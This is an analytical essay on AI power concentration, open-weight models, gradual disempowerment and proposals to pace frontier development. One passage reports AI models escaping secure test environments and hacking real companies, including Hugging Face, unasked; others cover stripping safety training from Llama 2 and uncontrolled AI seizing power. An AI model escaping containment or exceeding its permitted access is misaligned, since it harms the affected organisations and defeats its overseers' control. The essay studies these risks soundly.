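Speed would make any such attempt harder to stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. Courts and parliaments would have to react to new abilities at something like that pace, but their procedures would take as long as they do now, which would give an advantage to someone willing to ignore those procedures.

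### One dominant power or several

Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single highest decision-maker a "singleton". The decision-maker must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its position and to control the most important features of the world. It could be, for example, a dictator, a democratic world government or an AI system.

A singleton therefore need not be a Babel outcome. A world government might keep the peace and leave people free to live in very different ways. But no outside power could correct it if it became cruel or made a serious mistake, and people would have no other country to flee to.

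Several powers can resist each other and offer alternatives to each other, but they can also fight, or take risks because they fear falling behind. Most people could still have no power in such a world. If three governments each used AI to rule without their citizens' consent, there would be no singleton, but only a handful of people would have any say.

A large lead does not necessarily produce a singleton. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and many Americans would have opposed another war. An AI lead might be easier to use because AI could help its owner with everything from hacking to persuasion, and using it might not require killing anyone. If AI progress was accelerating, the lead would also keep growing over a similar four-year period while a rival tried to catch up.

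Who holds the power also matters, because a company, a state and an uncontrolled AI system have different strengths.

A company might have the best AI, but it normally has no army, police force or courts. It relies on a government to protect its buildings, enforce its contracts and permit its sales, so it is unlikely to seize power outright while the state can still act. A company could more easily gain power by becoming indispensable, for instance if a government could no longer run its offices or defend its networks without that company's models.

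A state already has the army and can force a company to cooperate. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had resisted the department on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. Anthropic's refusal did little to obstruct the department because another company was willing to take its place. Critics say OpenAI's agreement leaves room for surveillance of US citizens.

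Governments can also influence who gets the best models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives who accepted a role for the government but wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. A government that could grant or refuse access without giving reasons could reward its friends and weaken its critics, even if it owned no AI company.

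An AI system that nobody controls poses a different risk, since it might take power that no human meant to give it. Fortune reports that models from several developers have hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked. One such incident was an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents show that a developer can own a model, keep it internal and still fail to control what it does, though they were far from a takeover. Measures against human plotters could make this risk worse. If a company let only five people use its strongest model to limit misuse by insiders, fewer people would notice if the model misbehaved.

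### How close are the followers?

No company was far ahead in autumn 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Google's Gemini was closer to the top than it had been since February. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth new model in seven weeks.

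Which AI model ranks first depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If different companies lead in different kinds of work, customers and governments have reason to keep several of them in business.

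Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public model from a closed developer first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

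The lag is longer for hacking, one of the abilities that would matter most in a struggle for power. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on tests of cybersecurity skills and found a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI safety institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

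Given these numbers, no company has an unbeatable public lead yet. Followers have stayed close behind for more than two years, even though AI improved enormously. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

But a steady lag in days doesn't show whether the leader's advantage is growing. In the example of the two developers, the follower was always six months behind, even when the leader was hundreds of times more capable. To measure the advantage, one would need to know how much more the leader can do with its model at each moment, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

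All the comparisons use models that the public can test, and Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models private, the real lag might be six or nine months when the published one is three. Withholding those models could also slow the followers, some of whom learn from the leaders' public models. The gaps of 2026 may therefore be narrow partly because the leaders have usually released their models, a practice they are now reconsidering.

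### Would one cautious leader be safer?

Some people think a clear leader would be good, provided it was careful, because competition leaves developers less time for safety. Marks said that the companies keep building despite the dangers because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A developer six months ahead could spend four months testing a new model and still release it first, but one only two weeks ahead would lose its lead by doing the same.

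Having more developers also creates more chances for a disaster. Suppose that each developer of superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that these chances are independent. With five developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23 per cent. Governments might find it easier to inspect one project than a dozen.

The calculation covers only accidents. If a sole leader also had a 20 per cent chance of abusing its position, the total risk would be 24 per cent, slightly higher than with five competing developers. These percentages are invented, but the case for a single leader does depend on how likely it is to abuse its power, which nobody knows how to estimate in advance. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the people running the company are careful, and those people might act differently once they no longer had to worry about rivals, customers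 or staff.

A company also has to win the race before it can be the cautious leader. Each developer can tell itself that it must stay ahead because the others are less responsible. If they all believe this, they will race faster, even though the argument was supposed to end the race. The winner would be the fastest developer, which might not be the most careful one.

The main developers could also get more time for safety by all slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. A joint slowdown would avoid giving one developer control, but each would need a way to check that the others were keeping their word. A single leader wouldn't need those checks, but its lead would protect the public only for as long as it chose to use the time for safety.

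## What would sharing advanced AI widely achieve and risk?

Sharing advanced AI widely could spread its benefits and make it harder for any one group to dominate. It would also put dangerous abilities in more hands, and it might not stop people from slowly losing influence over their own societies. The effects depend on whether a developer lets the public use a model, gives away the model itself, shares the money it earns, or gives people a say in how to build the next one.

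A company can share one of these and keep the rest. Suppose a billion people use a free AI assistant for help with letters, homework and medical questions, but one company's board controls it. Users can't copy the model and receive none of the profit, and if the board decides that the assistant should avoid certain subjects, they can only accept it or leave. Airbnb, by contrast, runs copies of Chinese models on servers in the United States, and nobody can take those copies back. But Airbnb has no say in the design of the next version.

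### Cheaper use, in more languages

Use of AI has spread furthest, mainly because prices have fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year, faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than for game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

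In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a graduate-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time. Prices fall fastest just after an AI first reaches a given level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, but two years later they fall by less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, cheap access depends partly on having several developers, and a company far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to cut its prices.

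Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another is 24.5-fold for one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold for a harder one. Commenters on Roodman and Bye's article noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be a temporary subsidy. They also noted that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the result, and these probably get cheaper much more slowly than a benchmark answer.

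Making last year's AI cheap doesn't give everyone access to this year's. Few people could afford as much AI as OpenAI's heaviest internal users use in a day. The difference hardly matters for some purposes. A patient who wants to understand a doctor's letter only needs a model good enough to explain it. But in a lawsuit or a price negotiation, each side benefits from having a better model than the other.

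Translation is the use of AI that most resembles Pentecost. In June 2024, Google used a language model to help add 110 languages, including Wolof and Luo, to its translation service. It said more than 614 million people spoke the new languages. People who speak a small language can now read much that nobody would have paid to translate. But translation quality tends to be worse for languages with little written text to learn from, and Google decides which languages to support.

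### Giving away the model

An open-weight model gives people more control than a cheap service does. They can run it on their own machines, retrain it on private data, and keep using it if the developer changes its policies or goes bankrupt. Several strong ones appeared in late 2026. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published these scores, in per cent:

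| Model | Open weights? | DeepSWE (a common coding test) | Amazon's own tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |
| Ergo | Yes | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 77.9 | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |

Kimi and Ergo beat the closed models on the common coding test. They trail them on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon keeps out of its training data, and trail by more on scientific tasks. Amazon wrote the private test, which may have helped Ergo against Kimi, but it had little reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails the closed models. Common benchmarks may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

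People who have a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips, and running the model would take more. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon optimised it for its own chips, and it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. Smaller models are easier to run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

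American companies already use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told congressional investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The models also summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also names Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

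The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, expresses alarm about the models and compares them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model can run without contact with its maker, and the committees accept that running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. But a model might behave differently in rare situations that ordinary tests miss. Replacing a model can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one built into a larger system.

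The House Homeland Security Committee also calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the money-making stage has begun. A developer that gives away one model can charge for the next. Airbnb would still have its old copy, which is valuable protection when progress is slow. But if AI were improving very fast, a six-month-old copy might be nearly worthless against the latest version.

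### Sharing the money

Most people get their share of an economy's income as wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labour's share of US output stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century. A newer figure looks much lower. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

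The lower figure counts only employees, while broader measures add an estimate for the work of the self-employed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that workers suddenly lost ten points. Labour's share began to fall years before companies used much AI, so AI can't be the only cause. But if AI eventually replaces a large part of human work, wages will no longer spread income widely, and something else will have to.

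The public could own part of the AI companies. Norway's state investment fund already holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Governments could also pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done since 1982 with the returns on a fund built from oil revenue. It paid each eligible resident $1,702 in 2024.

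Suppose AI companies together earned $1 trillion in profit a year and the public received a tenth of it. That would come to about $300 a year for each person in the United States, or about $12 if it were shared among everyone in the world. A dividend could replace wages only if AI profits became far larger, and the size of each payment would depend heavily on who counts as "the public".

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which a company promises to give away part of any profits above some extreme level, such as 1 per cent of the world's output. The promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before an explosion. Each developer may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble while nobody knows who will win, but the winner no longer has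 that reason to agree afterwards.

OpenAI's history suggests that even an early promise to share profits can fail. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit instead received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth more than $100 billion. That left substantial money for the public purpose, but the company changed the terms just as large profits were becoming more plausible.

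The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that redistribution will be enough. Writing in Social Europe, he points out that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top while governments were supposed to spread them. He would rather have developers build AI that helps electricians, nurses and teachers do more, backed by public investment and action against dominant companies. He worries most about poor countries, where a decent job is often the only way out of poverty and no American dividend would arrive. But his proposal depends on people and AI being good at different things, and an intelligence explosion could leave few tasks where adding a person improves the result.

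### A say in how to build it

Public participation has produced some real decisions, mostly about how society uses technology. After public discussions of deepfake scams, Taiwan required social media advertisers to prove their identity. Tang reports that more than 1,400 California state employees spent ten weeks discussing how to make government more efficient, and that some of their more than 2,600 ideas informed executive action.

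There is less experience with letting the public decide how an AI model itself should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI assistant. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list, and later added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

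So the participants changed one line, which Anthropic chose. Tang suggests a stronger arrangement, in which a developer would promise in advance to adopt a public code of conduct if the process meets agreed standards. Even then, the discussion would not cover the largest decisions, such as whether to train a more powerful model.

Governments can also give universities and small companies the means to build their own models. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Researchers can do valuable work with it, including safety research that no company would pay for. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 320 times as many chips. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. That would not close the gap even if OpenAI stopped growing.

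### Cheap tools for attackers

Anything that makes AI easier to use also makes it easier to misuse, and the clearest evidence so far comes from hacking. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The software's developers had intended it for testing an organisation's defences.

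The agents let an attacker search tirelessly, quickly and at little cost, though the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses or in the tools the agents used. A forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now turn up in minutes. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Attackers used open-weight models, but they also bought illegally resold access to closed ones, so banning open weights would remove only some of the supply. However, the developer of a closed model can cut off an account when it notices abuse, which it couldn't do if the attacker were running downloaded weights.

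Safety training offers little protection once people can download a model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat to stop refusing harmful requests. The retrained model refused only about 1 per cent of the requests in two tests. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its open-weight model after release can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

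The same permanence protects honest users. A government or supplier can't take away a model that a hospital has downloaded, and the developer can't quietly retrain it to serve someone else's interests. Whether an irreversible release is wise depends mostly on what the model can do. So far, the harm from open-weight models has been serious but recoverable. It might not be recoverable if a future model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus.

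The reassuring part of the NCSC's warning may not hold for long. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a week after the warning, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking, anyone could download a model with this ability by mid-2027.

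### Does defence keep up?

If everybody has the same AI, software defenders should have an important advantage, because they can search their own programs before releasing them and the same model will tend to find the same flaws for both sides. As evidence of this effect, major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. By the end of that month, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a marked rise in attacks.

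*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, about why attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. AI agents work well when success is clear, as it is for an attacker, whose program either breaks in or doesn't, but defenders have no equally clear sign of success. An attacker also loses almost nothing when an attack fails. A bad patch can shut down the hospital or factory it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each change and answer for it.

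This problem is partly institutional, and better AI might reduce it by testing patches on a copy of the system first. But Chismon thinks automated defence will take time and research. Until then, sharing AI equally is likely to help attackers more in places with old software and few technical staff. A large bank can use the same model to improve its security within days, while a small town's water company may have nobody to install the updates.

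Defence is also easier in software, because a company can send a patch around the world in hours. If AI helped someone design a dangerous biological virus, another AI might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still need months to make enough of it. Equal access could therefore be reasonably safe in software but disastrous in biology.

### Letting defenders go first

A middle course is to release an ability in stages. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It first gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

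The chosen defenders thus had about two months' head start, though its value is hard to judge. An Epoch AI review in June found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Record numbers of patches suggest that defenders made good use of AI in 2026, though other models also contributed.

Anthropic chose which organisations got access first. There is a sound argument for starting with those whose software millions of people rely on, because one repair then protects all of those people. But a selected company can make its products safer than a competitor's and learn to work with a better model before others can. An American developer may also think first of American companies, although people elsewhere depend on software that none of the selected organisations maintain.

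*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, both within and across countries, and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies. Staged access could be compatible with this if the stages were short and the developer published its criteria, for instance by ranking software by how many people would suffer if it failed. How short the stages must be depends on the pace of progress. Two months of exclusive access mattered little to the balance of power in 2026, but if AI were making years of progress in two months, the first recipients might no longer need to wait for anyone else.

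### Sharing as part of the race

Sharing can also make developers race. A follower that starts from a free model has less catching up to do, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. Competitors can learn even from a closed model by training on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models in this way. In its report, the committee argues for an American alternative to China's open-weight models, so each country's free models give the other a reason to release more.

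Expectations could add to the pressure. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes how a rumour can ruin a sound bank when customers believe it will fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Similarly, governments that believe a rival is about to reach superintelligence may cut safety tests to get there first, even if the rival is years away. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", which could happen without a technological one.

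Sharing advanced AI widely might make the race to build it less intense if each side knew it would benefit no matter who won. That would require sharing the money from AI or the power to make decisions about it, and nobody has offered a rival country either one. Releasing models for free only lets a rival continue the race from a better starting point.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if nobody misuses AI and no company or government seizes control, people could still lose most of their influence through a process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more, though it is easy to overlook because every society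 so far has had it.

Ordinary decisions could remove that need, even if nobody making them wants humanity to lose power. A firm that has a person approve every investment loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Students avoid a profession that AI may soon take over, so fewer people can do the work, and employers turn to AI sooner. Companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of that profit persuading governments to allow it.

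The early stages might feel like success. If workers earn 60 units in an economy of 100, and AI makes the economy ten times larger while their share falls to 10 per cent, they would earn 100 units. They would be two-thirds richer, but businesses would have less reason to care what they want because their earnings would make up a much smaller share of the economy. In the severe version, people would also have to compete with AI systems for land and energy, and might be unable to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

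Culture could change in the same direction. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, and an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive without followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, the moody and sometimes hostile character "Sydney" that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily take on the same character.

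Cheap access for everyone wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment and could hasten it, because every employer could replace staff with AI. Public shares in AI companies would protect incomes better, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might find it easy to cut their dividends. Giving people a real say in decisions would address the problem most directly, as long as they keep using it themselves rather than leaving the decisions to their AI assistants.

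Jedlička considers a smooth decline unlikely because such scenarios leave out conflict. In them, each change reinforces the next, and almost nobody organises, protests or votes to reverse course. People have often resisted new technology, and they also change their minds about what a technology means for them. This is a fair criticism of forecasts of smooth decline, but resistance could also fail or start a wider conflict. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that resistance would have the best chance early, while a strike could still stop something important. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing such a decline.

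### Do shared tools make people think alike?

If billions of people consult a few models, their writing and opinions might converge without anyone intending it. Several experiments have found small versions of this effect. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. But they were also more similar to one another, by about 11 per cent for writers who received one idea.

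The convergence can favour one culture. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved Americans more time and led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. All the participants had access to the same tool, so equal access did not give the two cultures equal influence.

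AI writing assistants can shift people's opinions as well as their style. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. These participants leaned towards that answer in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The study measured views straight after the task, so it can't show whether the change lasted, but people use AI assistants repeatedly.

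Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different authors' essays significantly more alike. The similarity came mainly from the text the model supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Some of the convergence therefore comes from how developers train their models, which is encouraging because they could train them for more variety.

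## What could hold the leading developers in check?

At the end of 2026, little besides its own restraint would stop a frontier developer from letting AI improve itself as fast as possible. The companies' promises to slow down are voluntary, the White House's agreement with them has no legal force, and the strictest limits on automated research are still proposals. Some of those proposals could work, mainly because they would make a developer wait rather than leave courts and legislatures to catch up.

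### Slow institutions, fast loops

The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. By then ChatGPT, which had not existed when the case began, was changing how people search.

A developer that produces a substantially better model every six months would go through about ten generations during a court case lasting about five years. If recursive self-improvement cut the generation time to a month, it would go through about sixty. The court could still punish the company at the end, but by then the government might depend on the company too heavily for punishment to be realistic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a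 whole day to greet another tree.

A slow institution can control a fast process if the process has to wait for it. A medicines regulator may take a year to assess a drug, but the company can't sell it during that year. In most court cases, by contrast, a company carries on until somebody stops it, so every delay works in its favour.

Governments can also act quickly. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But taking a model off the market doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it for research.

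### How much would Anthropic's measures slow progress?

In September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

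Only Anthropic enforces these measures, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it is giving up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one set of training runs and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Because the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of possible dates for each milestone, and the forecasters look at how far the delay shifts them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median shift of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

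A six-week delay sets research back by only a few days because the rest of the work continues. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can still run experiments and improve training methods with the models they already have. They mainly lose six weeks of help from a better model. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster (an invented figure), the loss would be 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The estimate doesn't cover the delay's other benefits, such as making the model much harder to steal, which could be worth far more than three days.

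A waiting period has a larger effect because it lengthens every round of improvement. Amodei wants a law making all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found a modest effect, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

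Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The estimates compare as follows:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
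| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from one group's model or staff, so they may share the same mistakes. In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and only the cap comes close to that. Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog. After the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

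Extra time makes AI safer only if somebody uses it for safety research, which also needs chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask whether those chips should come from customers or from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 per cent. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. On these assumptions, moving chips into safety research reduces the risk much more than delay does. But the result depends on how quickly extra research makes AI safer, which is very hard to know in advance.

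### Writing the limits into law

A legal waiting period needs a clear starting point. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the exact parameters) of each new version of a model. For a set number of days, perhaps ten at first and eventually 90, the developer could use that version only for testing and further training.

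The rule would apply as soon as a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a big improvement into many small ones. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

A cap requires records of what the chips are doing. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log every job, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company that puts about two-thirds of its computing power into capabilities research would cut that share to 20 per cent, and the share serving customers would rise from 19 to 51 per cent.

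A waiting period needs similar records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could break almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips.

A company could also cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety research. The line between them is often unclear, because work such as finding a better way to make models follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which has longer-term benefits.

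### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation.

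Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years, until a fraud came to light in 2001 and brought down both firms. A company could also legally ignore a good auditor's advice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

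The accord could still help prepare for stronger checks. Auditors who already know a company's systems when Congress passes a law can start enforcing it sooner. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and says Anthropic has begun this. They could notice a problem within days, but access doesn't give them the power to stop anything, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment show that a company can still limit what the public learns.

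### A leaked bill

The power to stop a model would have to come from law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

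Faster progress would make that standard of proof harder to meet. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but government lawyers would first need evidence that a catastrophe was close. Gathering it could take months, during which the developer might train several more models.

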